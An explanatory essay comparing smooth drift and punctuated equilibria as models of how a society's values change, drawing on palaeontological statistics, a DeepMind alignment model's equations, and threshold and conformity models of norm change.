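# Punctuated Equilibria and Smooth Drift as Models of How Values Change

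## Two models of how a society's values move

Smooth drift and punctuated equilibria are two models of how a society's values change. Under smooth drift, values move by many small steps, and no single year matters much. Under punctuated equilibria, long periods of little change alternate with rare, large and rapid shifts. The term "punctuated equilibria" was coined in palaeontology in 1972, and social scientists have since applied it to laws, organisations and technologies. The difference matters because people and institutions have to keep up with changing values, and a habit that works well for small steps may work badly for a rare big one.

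### The value landscape

In a town that draws all its water from one reservoir, attitudes to saving water can range from "use what you like" to "every litre counts". In a run of wet years, a strict attitude makes neighbours quarrel over lawns for no benefit, while in a drought a lax attitude empties the reservoir. Plotting how well the town would do with each attitude gives a curve with a peak. This curve is the town's *value landscape*, which shows how well each possible set of values serves people under present conditions. Its highest point is the *optimum*, written E(t) because it can change over time t. A drought moves the optimum towards the strict end.

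The picture comes from biology. Sewall Wright introduced the "fitness landscape" as a metaphor for evolution, in which lineages climb from regions of low fitness to regions of higher fitness, as Duran-Nebreda, Bentley and colleagues explain in *On the multiscale dynamics of punctuated evolution* (2024). Such a landscape can have many peaks, with valleys between them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a simpler one with a single peak. The three work at Google DeepMind and model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant, but their account of how the optimum moves does not depend on the assistants. A person's utility in their model falls off with distance from the optimum:

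utility = exp(−β × distance²)

The constant β sets how steeply utility falls with distance from the optimum. At the usual setting of β = 2, someone half a unit away gets 61 per cent of the maximum utility, and someone a full unit away gets 14 per cent.

"Best" here means only most advantageous under present conditions. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their model cannot distinguish a healthy shift from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that people who keep older values during a harmful shift may be doing the right thing.

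The townspeople's attitudes to water are their *held values*, V(t), which may lag behind the optimum, E(t), for years. Norms and laws are distinct from both. A *social norm* is a shared rule that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to approve. In this town, one norm might be that a decent household keeps its lawn green. A hosepipe ban is a law. All of these can change at different speeds. If the dam cracks overnight, the optimum jumps at once, the council may pass a ban within a week, and the residents may still resent the ban ten years later.

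Tomašev and colleagues treat E and V as separate variables but give norms and laws no variable of their own. In their basic model, norms and laws are part of the environment that sets the optimum. In an extension, institutions pull E towards the population's average values at a rate called institutional responsiveness. This simplification is reasonable in a simulation, but it creates a problem for anyone with real data, because nobody measures E directly. Surveys measure something close to V, and statute books record laws.

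### The two equations

In the drift model the optimum takes one small step at every tick of the clock:

E(t+1) = E(t) + δ·η

Here η is a vector of length one in a random direction, and δ is the step length. Tomašev and colleagues normally set δ to 0.002 and run 10,000 steps. They represent values in 60 dimensions, 40 for those common to the whole society and 20 for those that matter only in particular communities.

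In the shock model the optimum of the 40 common dimensions jumps, with a fixed probability at each step:

E(t) = clip(E(t−1) + D·η, [−1, 1])

The jump length D is much larger than δ, and "clip" limits each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. One of the paper's experiments uses a jump of 0.8, which is as long as 400 drift steps in a straight line. Spread across 40 dimensions, that jump moves a typical coordinate by about 0.13, so a shock in this model is more like a moderate shift in many values at once than a reversal of one.

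Shocks arrive with a fixed probability p per step, so the average wait is 1/p steps, and a long calm does not change the chance of a shock at the next step.

Tomašev and colleagues treat the two mechanisms as complementary, and both can operate at the same time. Their examples of drift are population ageing and the shift from farming to industry. For shocks, they cite technological breakthroughs and ecological crises that abruptly change what people gain from cooperating in the old way.

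### Random walks and trends

Those two examples of drift have a direction. Populations, for instance, age for decades in a row, which looks more like a *trend*, a change that keeps one direction. The drift equation describes a *random walk*, in which each step is as likely to undo the last one as to extend it.

In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) distinguish between the mean and the variance of a series of steps in a discussion of human evolution. The mean determines whether the series has a long-run direction, and the variance determines how much it fluctuates along the way. A series of tiny steps is therefore directional if they consistently lean one way, while a series of large steps that cancel out is not.

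After n steps, a random walk is typically about √n step-lengths from its start, while a trend is n step-lengths away. With steps of 0.002, the walk covers about 0.2 in 10,000 steps and the trend covers 20. The walk would need about 160,000 steps to move as far as a single shock of 0.8. An observer can use a long record of a trend to help predict the next step, but can learn only the likely size of the next step from a long record of an unbiased random walk.

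In their 2026 model, Tomašev and colleagues simulate drift as a random walk but replace it with a trend, E(t) = vt, when they solve their equations by hand. They present this as a standard simplification, and it makes the algebra tractable, but it also replaces random movement with steady movement in one direction. Biologists who model a moving optimum usually treat these as separate scenarios. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* lists a single sudden change, a gradual and typically linear movement, and random fluctuation around either a fixed value or a trend, and recommends the linear scenario for continued climate change.

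A random walk can have steps of any size. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, a study of how fossil series preserve evolutionary change, requires only that each change be independent of the earlier values and come from a distribution with mean zero. The shock process also meets this definition, as long as the optimum stays away from the bounds where clipping begins. Drift and shocks therefore differ in how the movement is distributed over time, and either kind of movement can occur with or without a trend. A society's values could follow a trend through small steps or through jumps that mostly go the same way.

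Directional trends are hard to find in fossils. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite an analysis by the palaeontologist Gene Hunt of 251 sequences of fossil traits, in which a directional model fitted best in only 5 per cent of cases. More sensitive methods raise the figure to 13 per cent. The fossil record may miss brief directional episodes, and values may change differently from physical traits. Still, the result is a reason not to treat steady change in one direction as the default.

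### Where the terms come from

In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), Eldredge and Gould attacked a view of evolution they named phyletic gradualism. On that view, a whole ancestral population slowly and evenly becomes a new species across all or most of its range. The fossil record should then contain long series of intermediate forms. It seldom does, and palaeontologists since Darwin had attributed this to the record being incomplete.

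Eldredge and Gould replied that many of the breaks are real. They argued that new species form quickly in small, isolated populations at the edge of the parent species' range and then spread, so a collector working in the old range finds one stable form and then, abruptly, another. One of their two main examples was a trilobite, *Phacops rana*, whose eyes have vertical rows of lenses. In the shallow seas over the interior of North America, the number of rows dropped from 18 to 17 and then to 15, remaining stable for a long time at each count. Samples with mixed counts came only from short intervals in a marginal sea around New York.

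The word "equilibria" reflects Eldredge and Gould's view of a species as a self-regulating system that resists disturbance. In their view, stability is the norm, and the birth of a new species is a rare and difficult event that breaks it. Why species stay so stable is still an open question, and Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, points to many competing hypotheses. Jablonski also defines *stasis* as negligible *net* change, so a species in stasis may fluctuate a good deal and end up where it began.

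Social scientists adopted the pattern but mostly dropped the geography. In 1993 the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied it to public policy, and others have used it for work groups, companies and technologies. Jablonski, a palaeontologist at the University of Chicago, objects that "punctuated equilibrium" has become a "blanket term" for sudden change at any level and in any system, including education policy. Jablonski thinks the phrase should go back to its original meaning, a pattern of change in the form of species over geological time.

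Eldredge, by contrast, has joined Duran-Nebreda and colleagues in extending the idea to culture and technology. They call the broader idea "punctuated evolution" and define it as alternation between stability and rapid bursts of change, caused by feedback across several scales. The term will probably not be limited to fossils again. But Jablonski's complaint is a strong one when applied to values, because the loose usage covers at least two different mechanisms.

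### Shocks from outside and equilibria that give way

In the 2026 model, if there is no drift, the optimum stays still between shocks only because nothing moves it. No force holds it in place and no pressure builds up during the calm, so the equation lacks the equilibrium that the term "punctuated equilibria" implies. Tomašev and colleagues also write of "abrupt exogenous shocks", meaning shocks from outside the system, and that phrase fits their equation better. Outside causes also appear in the wider tradition, where Duran-Nebreda and colleagues give a volcanic eruption or a meteorite impact as the simplest case of punctuated evolution.

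Social theorists usually use "punctuated equilibrium" to mean a stable state that resists pressure for a long time and then gives way. The values people hold can therefore jump even when the optimum moves smoothly. Suppose the climate around the town dries slowly over thirty years, gradually moving the optimum towards thrift. Each household keeps watering its lawn because the neighbours do and a brown lawn draws remarks. Then one summer enough households stop watering that the remarks stop too, and the rest of the street follows within months.

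The optimum can just as easily change abruptly while people's values change gradually. If the dam cracks overnight and residents change their minds one by one over fifteen years, a yearly survey would show a smooth curve. Whether a record of people's values shows smooth or abrupt change is therefore weak evidence of how the optimum changed.

The 2026 model can produce the slow response to the cracked dam but not the sudden collapse of the lawn norm. People in it move towards the optimum, their neighbours' average and their assistant's picture of them, with each pull proportional to the distance. If the optimum is fixed, the system moves smoothly towards its only stable state, with no threshold at which it would change suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues list these linear updates among the model's limitations. By contrast, a landscape with several peaks allows sudden jumps between them, which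 Duran-Nebreda and colleagues note may follow either from a large disturbance or from gradual change in the environment.

The two mechanisms also lead to different forecasts. If shocks are memoryless, a shock is just as likely after thirty quiet years as it was in the first. In the story of the lawns, thirty years of drying have brought the norm close to collapse, and an observer could have predicted this by watching the reservoir instead of the lawns.

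### A toy pair

Two artificial processes make the contrast between drift and shocks exact. In each, an optimum can move every year along an unbounded line. In process A, it takes a random step every year, drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance 0.02. In process B, it has a 2 per cent chance each year of jumping by 1, with up and down equally likely, and otherwise stays still. The variance of B's yearly step is 0.02 × 1² = 0.02, the same as A's.

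| | Process A (drift) | Process B (shocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical movement in one year | about 0.14 | none |
| Chance of a step of size 1 or more in a given year | about 1 in 650 billion | 1 in 50 |
| Chance of ten years without any movement | zero | 82% |
| Variance after n years | 0.02 × n | 0.02 × n |
| Standard deviation after 50 years | 1 | 1 |

Both processes have the same spread over fifty years, but Process A ends within 0.1 of its starting point in about 8 per cent of runs, while Process B ends exactly at its starting point in about 46 per cent. In 36 per cent of Process B's runs no jump occurs, and in another 10 per cent the jumps cancel out.

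Neither process has a trend, but a weak trend added to either could go unnoticed for generations. A trend of 0.01 units a year would move either process 0.5 units in fifty years, half the typical random spread over that period. Because the spread also grows with time, the trend would take 200 years to match it.

Processes with equal variance can also cause different amounts of harm. On the utility curve above with β = 2, someone who starts the year exactly at the optimum and does not adjust loses an average of 3.8 per cent of their utility by the end of the year under process A and 1.7 per cent under process B. A jump reduces utility by 86 per cent, but no loss on that curve can exceed 100 per cent, which limits the damage from rare large moves. If the loss grew with the square of the distance from the optimum, without limit, the two averages would be identical.

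## Telling drift from jumps in a record of change

The variance after n years is 0.02 × n in both processes, so an observer who knew only how widely values had spread after fifty years could not tell process A from process B. The processes differ in the distribution of their changes. Process A produces mostly small and middling steps, while process B produces long runs of zeros and an occasional step of 1. *Kurtosis* measures this difference. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Fourth powers give the largest deviations most of the weight, so kurtosis is high when rare extremes account for much of the spread. Every normal curve has a kurtosis of 3, however wide it is.

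The yearly steps of process A follow a normal curve, so their kurtosis is 3. In process B, 2 per cent of yearly steps are +1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The average square and the average fourth power of the steps are therefore both 0.02, and the kurtosis is 0.02/0.02² = 50.

Adding up the changes over longer periods shrinks this excess. For independent steps from a single distribution, the excess over n years is the yearly excess divided by n.

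| Length of period | Variance (A and B) | Kurtosis of A | Kurtosis of B | Chance that B does not jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.02 | 3 | 50 | 98% |
| 10 years | 0.2 | 3 | 7.7 | 82% |
| 50 years | 1 | 3 | 3.9 | 36% |
| 200 years | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 2% |

At fifty-year intervals the excess kurtosis is only about 0.9. The standard error of a kurtosis estimate from N normal observations is roughly √(24/N), so it would take about 110 intervals, or some 5,500 years of records, for an excess of that size to be two standard errors above zero.

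Jumps of very unequal size can be an exception. *From Lévy to Brownian*, a study of random movement modelled on bacteria, considers step lengths whose probability falls off as a power of the length. Sums of steps approach a normal curve if the exponent is 3 or more, but not if it is between 1 and 3. If the sizes of social upheavals followed a power law with an exponent in that lower range, the heavy tail would remain even in a record with one entry per century.

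Short records have a different weakness. Thirty-six per cent of fifty-year records of process B contain no jump (0.98^50) and show only a flat line. Another 37 per cent contain exactly one jump, which gives the fifty yearly changes a kurtosis of 48, the highest possible for fifty observations of any process. If shocks were ten times rarer, nearly every record would contain either no jump or one, and those with one would still have a kurtosis of 48.

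Measurement error makes drift and jumps even harder to tell apart. Suppose a yearly survey of process B misses the true value by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each measured yearly change then contains two such errors, with a combined variance of 0.02, equal to that of the real change. This cuts the excess kurtosis to a quarter, so the kurtosis falls from 50 to about 15. Sampling error made up a similar share of the variance, 44 per cent on average, in the fossil series that the palaeontologist Gene Hunt compiled.

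### Fitting competing models to one series

With clean yearly data, a single jump of size 1 would be enough to identify process B, since process A almost never produces one. In practice nobody knows the candidate processes in advance, so palaeontologists fit several models to the same series. The simple models are a random walk, a trend and stasis. In stasis, each observation is an independent draw around a fixed average, so the spread does not grow with time. Mixed models join segments, such as two periods of stasis at different levels with a jump between them.

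For each model, the analyst finds the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. The probability at that best fit is the likelihood, L. Extra parameters always improve the fit, so the usual score, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), includes a penalty for them:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, and the lowest score is best. Analysts then turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. A model that scores two points higher than the best model gets 37 per cent of the best model's weight.

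In Hunt's 2007 analysis of 251 series, a trend fitted best in only 5 per cent, and random walks and stasis split the rest about evenly. None of these three models allowed for a jump. Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard (2015), in *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution*, added punctuations and switches between modes, and fitted the larger set of models to 709 series. Stasis throughout fitted best in 38 per cent, a trend throughout in 9 per cent, and a random walk or a mixed model in 53 per cent. In 2016 the palaeontologist Kjetil Voje fitted only the three simple models to 450 series and found 34 per cent stasis, 12 per cent trends and 54 per cent random walks.

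Stasis accounts for 38 per cent of the series in the 2015 analysis, or 63 per cent if series with stasis over only part of their length also count. Those additional series are the closest in these figures to long calm broken by change. Palaeontologists disagree about how to define stasis, and the definition determines which figure bears on the claim that stasis dominates. Lieberman and Strotz argue in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023* that most recent challenges to the theory come from changed definitions of stasis and not from new data. The statistical definition is loose, since it sets no limit on the size of the fluctuations.

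Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard also found that different traits in the same lineage shifted at different times, whereas a shock in the model by Tomašev and colleagues moves all 40 common dimensions at once. When Hunt and colleagues simulated traits that followed a long record of global temperature, the mix of best-fitting models resembled the one in real fossils. A trait can therefore look static while closely following an optimum that fluctuates with no net change. By the same reasoning, stable held values don't prove that people resist change.

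Even when a mixed model clearly fits a record best, the fit cannot show whether a memoryless shock caused a jump or a strained equilibrium gave way. Hunt (2008), in *Gradual or pulsed evolution*, defines a punctuated explanation as one in which the rules of change shift, so that net change temporarily replaces the normal stasis. Process B follows one rule throughout, yet a record of it with a single jump also looks like two calm periods with a break between them.

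The method also needs a lot of data. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* reports tests on simulated series whose true model was known. With five observations, the tests identified every simulated trend as a random walk, and usually did the same with stasis. With more than 25, the correct model got a weight above 0.9 in both cases. A survey question that pollsters have asked five or ten times is therefore a poor candidate for this analysis.

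For true random walks, the weight of the correct model fell as the series got longer, to about 0.6 at 200 observations. This follows from the AIC. A random walk is a trend with an average step of zero, so the trend model always fits at least as well, and in a long series the penalty for its one extra parameter is only two points. If all other models have negligible weight, the random walk's weight cannot exceed 0.73. A modest weight for a trend in a long series is therefore weak evidence that a trend exists.

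Measurement error makes drift and jumps harder to tell apart. In *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, Ergon (2026) found that the variance of the steps is extremely hard to estimate when measurement errors are realistic. The estimate often comes out negative, which is impossible for a variance, so the analyst has to set it to zero. The fitted model is then a steady trend plus measurement error, and it may overstate or understate the real trend. Kurtosis should be even harder to estimate from such data because it depends on fourth powers.

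### Gaps between observations

Sampling once a decade hides a jump among years of calm, as the falling kurtosis of process B shows. Gaps can also make gradual change look sudden. *Identification of the mode of evolution* simulated the growth of limestone platforms, where sediment stops building up when the sea level falls, and then traced how known evolutionary series would appear in the rock. Trends appeared as jumps wherever they crossed a long gap, random walks sometimes did, and stasis never did. The longest gaps affected the record more than the total time missing did. Two sites whose completeness differed by only 2 per cent preserved the same trends very differently, because one had a few very long gaps.

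Dating errors can make gradual change look like a jump. Malmgren, Berggren and Lohmann saw a burst of change within 0.6 million years in a lineage of foraminifera, single-celled organisms with shells, and suggested that such "punctuated gradualism" might be common. MacLeod later revised the dates and showed that the rock containing the burst had built up unusually slowly, so the change was squeezed into a thinner layer. With the new dates, the change was gradual.

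Gaps in survey data can also make drift look like a jump. If pollsters ask a question every year until 1990 and then not again until 2010, an analyst who treats those last two surveys as if they were a year apart will mistake twenty years of steady change for a jump. Using the actual dates avoids this error.

The interval also affects whether a trend is visible. Ben‐Dor and Barkai point out that a weak but persistent push looks like noise over short intervals and like a trend over long ones. With a trend of 0.01 a year added to process A, the value moves against the trend in 47 per cent of single years, 31 per cent of fifty-year periods and about 1 per cent of thousand-year periods. Discussing human prehistory in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, Bentley and O'Brien (2012) stress that the suddenness of a shift also depends on scale. A change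 that takes thirty years looks gradual on a chart of one century and abrupt on a chart of ten thousand years.

### Averages over many people

Most records of values are averages, and averaging hides jumps that people make at different times. Suppose each of the town's 1,000 residents follows process B independently, with long calm periods and rare jumps. In a typical year about 20 of them jump, some up and some down, and the town's average moves by about 0.004. The excess kurtosis of that movement is 47/1,000, or 0.047, so a chart of the average looks like smooth drift. If the residents all jumped upwards in different years, the average would look like a trend.

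The average keeps the full excess kurtosis of 47 only if everyone jumps together. High kurtosis in national survey averages is therefore evidence that many people changed at once, but little can be inferred from low kurtosis about how individuals change. They could be drifting, or jumping at different times. Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can distinguish these two cases. Surveys that draw a fresh sample each time cannot follow individuals, but they can show whether disagreement is growing. In the town, the variance between residents would rise by 0.02 a year while the average barely moved.

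### Calm and volatile series in one pool

Because single records are short, researchers often pool changes from many series, as political scientists do with government budgets. Pooling can produce heavy tails even when every series only drifts. Suppose 90% of values drift with a yearly variance of 0.01 and the other 10% with a variance of 0.11. The average variance is 0.02, and each series on its own has a kurtosis of 3, but the pooled changes have a kurtosis of 9.75. Although no value ever pauses or jumps, the pooled changes cluster near zero because most values drift slowly, and they include extremes because a few are much more volatile.

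Measuring change over longer intervals can help distinguish drift from jumps. When the interval grows from a year to a decade, the kurtosis of a pool of drifting series stays at 9.75 because the same values remain volatile, whereas the excess kurtosis from independent jumps would fall to a tenth. Dividing each series by its own standard deviation before pooling also removes the excess kurtosis caused by differences in volatility between series. Neither method is fully reliable if volatility changes over time within a series, as it would in a society with both calm and turbulent decades.

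Biologists have met a similar problem in comparing species. In *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022) distinguish historical changes in a group's average form from changes in how readily the group explores new forms. They find that both were substantial in mammals, and conclude that abrupt changes and long periods of stasis are compatible with gradual evolution. Heavy tails in a mixed collection of values may likewise be compatible with gradual change.

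### Why recent change looks faster

The speeds of modern and ancient change are also hard to compare because the records have different intervals. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts and buildings, including arrowheads, pottery, pipe stems and longhouses. The rates were expressed in *darwins*, which measure change in the natural logarithm of a dimension per million years. They fell as the measured interval grew, with a slope of about −0.6 on logarithmic scales. For 503 rates from animals, the slope was about −0.8.

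Over one year the typical cultural rate was 21,989 darwins, a change of 2.2 per cent. Over a thousand years the total change was larger, at 42 per cent, but the rate was 63 times lower, at 348.5 darwins. With a slope of −0.6, a change measured over ten years will seem about 16 times as fast as one measured over a thousand, even if nothing has sped up. Perreault concludes that this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration of human technology towards the present. For the same reason, finding faster change in yearly opinion polls than in Seshat, a databank that records past societies at hundred-year steps, would not by itself show that values now change faster.

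The slope roughly indicates the kind of movement. A steady trend has the same rate at every interval, so its slope is 0. The typical distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of time, so its slope is −0.5. Change that never accumulates has a slope of −1. The cultural figure is close to that of a random walk, but slightly nearer to stasis. This slope cannot separate drift from shocks, however, because the typical (root-mean-square) movement of A and B grows in exactly the same way.

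O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) raise a serious objection even to this limited reading. In *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, they argue that measurement error alone makes measured rates fall as the time interval lengthens. An error of 1 per cent in the size of an arrowhead adds about 10,000 darwins over one year but only 10 over a thousand. They tested this on five biological data sets by shuffling the amounts of change among the time intervals, which destroys any real link between the two. In the largest set, with 5,886 comparisons of body size, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9 per cent of the variation in rates, compared with 85.6 per cent for curves fitted to shuffled data.

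Pure error would give a slope of −1, so Perreault's slope of −0.6 suggests that real change accumulates in artefacts. But error probably inflates the rates at the shortest intervals, so the true slope could be shallower. Either way, rates are best compared over equal intervals, as O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend. They cite a study of bird extinctions that used 100-year windows throughout and did not find the highest rate in the present. *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* proposes measuring the variance of change per unit of time instead. This measure works for random walks, including A and B, where it is 0.02 at every interval, but not for stasis or a trend.

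Ben Lambert and colleagues, in work reported by Inside Science, measured how fast pop songs from 1960 to 2010, nineteenth-century novels, medical articles and American cars changed. They compared these rates with those of a dozen animals, including Darwin's finches, that biologists had tracked over similarly short periods. The cultural rates were comparable to those of many of the animal populations, which makes the pace of modern culture look less exceptional.

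All these measurements are of things people made, and Perreault doubts how far the archaeological results extend to social norms and institutions. The archaeological sample is also biased against jumps. When one style of pottery abruptly replaces another, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the inhabitants changed their habits or new people moved in. Perreault therefore kept only series from populations that seemed continuous, which probably excluded some of the fastest cultural changes.

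## Models and experiments on how norms shift

Researchers can seldom tell from the record of a jump what caused it. Models and laboratory experiments can help, because the researcher chooses the causes and watches what follows. Most of this work deals with norms and conventions, which are easier to count than values. A *convention*, such as driving on the right, is a shared habit that people follow only because they expect others to. With a *social norm*, people also approve of those who follow it and blame those who don't.

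### Thresholds

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model in which people join in a behaviour once enough others have done so. The number a person needs to see is that person's *threshold*. Suppose 100 households on a street all water their lawns, and their thresholds for stopping are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The household with threshold 0 stops whatever the others do. The household with threshold 1 then stops, followed by the household with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have stopped.

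If only the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, the first household still stops watering, but nobody else is willing to be second, and 99 lawns stay green. The two streets would give nearly identical results in an opinion poll.

The same rule can turn smooth drift into a jump. Suppose the thresholds, measured as shares of the street, follow a normal curve, and a drying climate slowly lowers their average. The street settles when the share of households that have stopped, x, equals the share whose threshold is x or less:

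x = Φ((x − μ)/σ)

Here μ is the average threshold, σ is the standard deviation of the thresholds, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. The results below assume that every lawn on the street starts green.

| Average threshold μ | Households that stop, similar thresholds (σ = 0.2) | Households that stop, varied thresholds (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.7% | 50% |
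| 0.40 | 3.3% | 77% |
| 0.36 | 8.3% | 82% |
| 0.35 | 99.9% | 83% |

When households have similar thresholds (a standard deviation below about 0.4), almost nothing happens for a long time, and then one more small step makes the whole street switch. With more varied thresholds, the change is steep in places but never jumps, because many households act regardless of what their neighbours do.

The jump is also hard to reverse. If the climate turned wetter again, nearly all the lawns on the street with similar thresholds would stay brown until the average threshold rose to about 0.64, well above its starting value of 0.50. At an average of 0.50, the lawns on such a street can therefore be mostly green or mostly brown, depending on the street's history.

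### Hidden preferences

People may follow a norm in public while privately rejecting it, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, trace the same behaviour in an older model by the economist George Akerlof. In that model, breaking a norm brings a material gain but costs the person some reputation, and the loss is proportional to the share of people who support the norm. Believers also feel discomfort when they break it. An unbeliever therefore complies as long as

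weight of reputation × share of supporters > material gain from breaking the norm.

Suppose the weight is 1 and the gain is 0.3. Unbelievers then comply while more than 30 per cent of people support the norm. If support starts at 90 per cent and falls by one percentage point a year, everyone complies for about sixty years. Then, within a year or two, all the unbelievers stop, and compliance drops from 100 per cent to about 29 per cent, even though support has fallen at the same steady rate throughout.

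In practice, people cannot see how many others support a norm. If they infer support from compliance, a norm can survive with hardly any believers left, because people who comply without believing in it assume that the others do believe. Psychologists call this mistake *pluralistic ignorance*. An accurate, well-publicised poll might be enough to end such a norm, even if nobody's material conditions change.

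Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023), in *Social Norms and Social Change*, model people who have convictions of their own but also want to conform. They find that average behaviour changes more slowly than beliefs about proper behaviour, so behaviour is a late sign of what people value. Better information shortens the delay. In the model, people's average estimate of what others do is lower than what others actually do, which in turn is lower than the average belief about what is right. Pollsters would therefore underestimate behaviour if they based their forecasts on what people think others do, and overestimate it if they used what people think is right.

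### Conventions that errors overturn

The economist H. Peyton Young showed in 1993 that a convention can collapse even when nothing drifts. People in Young's model usually choose the best reply to what others have done recently, but occasionally make a random error. In a simplified version, twenty people follow an old convention. When two people meet, they earn 1 each if both follow the old convention, 3 each if both follow a new one, and nothing if they follow different ones. If a share x of people followed the new convention in the last round, choosing it now earns 3x on average and choosing the old one earns 1 − x. The new convention is the better reply once x exceeds a quarter, which takes at least six of the twenty people.

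If each of the twenty people errs 5 per cent of the time, six or more err in the same round about once in 3,000 rounds. When fewer than six err, they return to the old convention at once. When six or more err, the new convention becomes everyone's best reply, and about nineteen of the twenty follow it in the next round. The old convention therefore lasts 3,000 rounds on average, but the switch takes only one round. Going back would take at least sixteen simultaneous errors, which is so unlikely that the new, better convention is practically permanent.

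A single rule thus produces both long persistence and fast tipping. The waiting time is also memoryless, as in process B, so memoryless jumps can come from inside a society as well as from outside it.

This explanation works less well for societies of realistic size. With 40 people instead of 20, eleven must err together, and the average wait grows from 3,000 rounds to about 340,000. In a nation where anyone might meet anyone, chance alone would practically never overturn a convention. Another economist, Glenn Ellison, showed in the same year that change can come much sooner if people deal mainly with a few neighbours, because a small cluster can switch first and the new convention can then spread from it. A minority that deliberately follows the new convention in every round can also trigger the change in place of random errors.

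### Popularity bias

Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues (2022), in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*, get both kinds of change from one formula by varying how strongly people follow the crowd. In each round, every person chooses among many options:

chance of choosing option i ∝ (share of people using i)^J × exp(β × utility of i)

The exponent J is the *popularity bias*. At J = 0 popularity has no effect. At J = 1 an option with twice as many users is twice as attractive, and at J = 2 it is four times as attractive. The *transparency*, β, is how clearly people can see which options are better. In each round, a few people also invent a better or worse variant of an existing option.

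In simulations with 1,000 people and β = 0.25, utility rose smoothly at J = 0. At J = 1.5 it stayed flat for long periods and then jumped. The transition lies at J = 1, and Vidiella and colleagues explain it by following a single inventor in a population that otherwise uses one option. The invention starts with a share of only 1/N, where N is the number of people, and a J above 1 shrinks that small share further. For at least one person to be expected to choose it in the next round, its extra utility must exceed

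(J − 1)/β × ln(N − 1).

At J = 1 this barrier is zero, so any improvement can survive. With 1,000 people and β = 0.25, it is 1.4 at J = 1.05, 2.8 at J = 1.1 and 5.5 at J = 1.2. If the effects of inventions follow a standard normal curve, about 8 per cent of inventions exceed 1.4, 0.3 per cent exceed 2.8 and 1 in 60 million exceed 5.5. Small improvements keep appearing and vanishing, so the population changes only when a rare invention exceeds the barrier.

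Vidiella and colleagues also calculate that change should stop in a large population once (J − 1)/β exceeds about 1.4. Their simulations do not fit this limit well. Runs with ratios of 2 (J = 1.5) and 7.5 both keep changing in jumps, probably because people in those runs also misjudge utility at random and so adopt some unpopular options. The formula probably predicts where change becomes slow and jerky better than where it ends.

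Some conformity speeds up improvement in this model. Median utility rose furthest at a J of about 1.1, just above the transition. The environment stays fixed in every run, so neither drift nor shocks in the optimum can explain the jumps.

### Opinions that suddenly merge

A slow change in tolerance can have the same effect. In *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution*, Chau, Wong and colleagues (2014) place opinions on a line from 0 to 1 and let people meet in random pairs. If two opinions differ by less than a tolerance d₁, each person moves a fifth of the way towards the other. If they differ by at least a larger distance d₂, each moves away by a twentieth of the gap. Otherwise, neither changes. The population settles into clusters, and people in neighbouring clusters no longer influence each other.

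A slow rise in tolerance can make opinions change suddenly. Suppose two equal clusters sit at 0.3 and 0.7 and tolerance, d₁, starts at 0.2. As d₁ climbs to 0.39, nobody's opinion changes, because the clusters are 0.4 apart. Once d₁ passes 0.4, people in each cluster begin to listen to people in the other, and both clusters move to 0.5.

The model can produce only a limited number of such jumps, because clusters merge but never split. If both distances keep drifting, the population ends in one moderate cluster or two extreme ones and stays there. Chau and colleagues propose modeling splitting next. Some psychologists also doubt that people move away from opinions they dislike, but the merger in this example does not depend on their doing so.

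### What a jump can tell an observer

In all of these models, as in the story of the drying town, a jump in behaviour does not prove that there was an outside shock, even when a dramatic event comes just before it. The size of the jump is also a poor guide to the size of its trigger. Broadstreet's *Social change*, an essay on a blog about historical political economy, gives the example of George Floyd's murder in May 2020, which set off a cascade of protests even though police brutality had long been widespread in the United States.

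Growing disagreement may signal that a norm is about to shift. Vidiella and colleagues lined up 108 jumps from their simulations and found that the variety of options in use rose sharply just before each jump and fell afterwards. This rise would not precede a jump caused by an outside shock. It also lasted only a few rounds, so occasional surveys could easily miss it. If people hide their preferences, their behaviour would not show it either, since behaviour stays uniform until the norm breaks. Anonymous questions about private beliefs are more likely to reveal the disagreement.

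Conformity also affects when a norm breaks and how abruptly. Psychologists call cultures with strong norms and little tolerance for deviance *tight*, and more permissive ones *loose*. *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (De, Nau and colleagues, 2018) gives conformity a weight of m and personal payoff a weight of 1 − m. When the line between following and breaking the norm is sharp, a better norm held by a minority can spread only if its payoff advantage exceeds m/(1 − m). This threshold is 0.25 at m = 0.2 and 0.67 at m = 0.4. At m = 0.5 or more, the better norm cannot spread because payoffs in the model always differ by less than 1.

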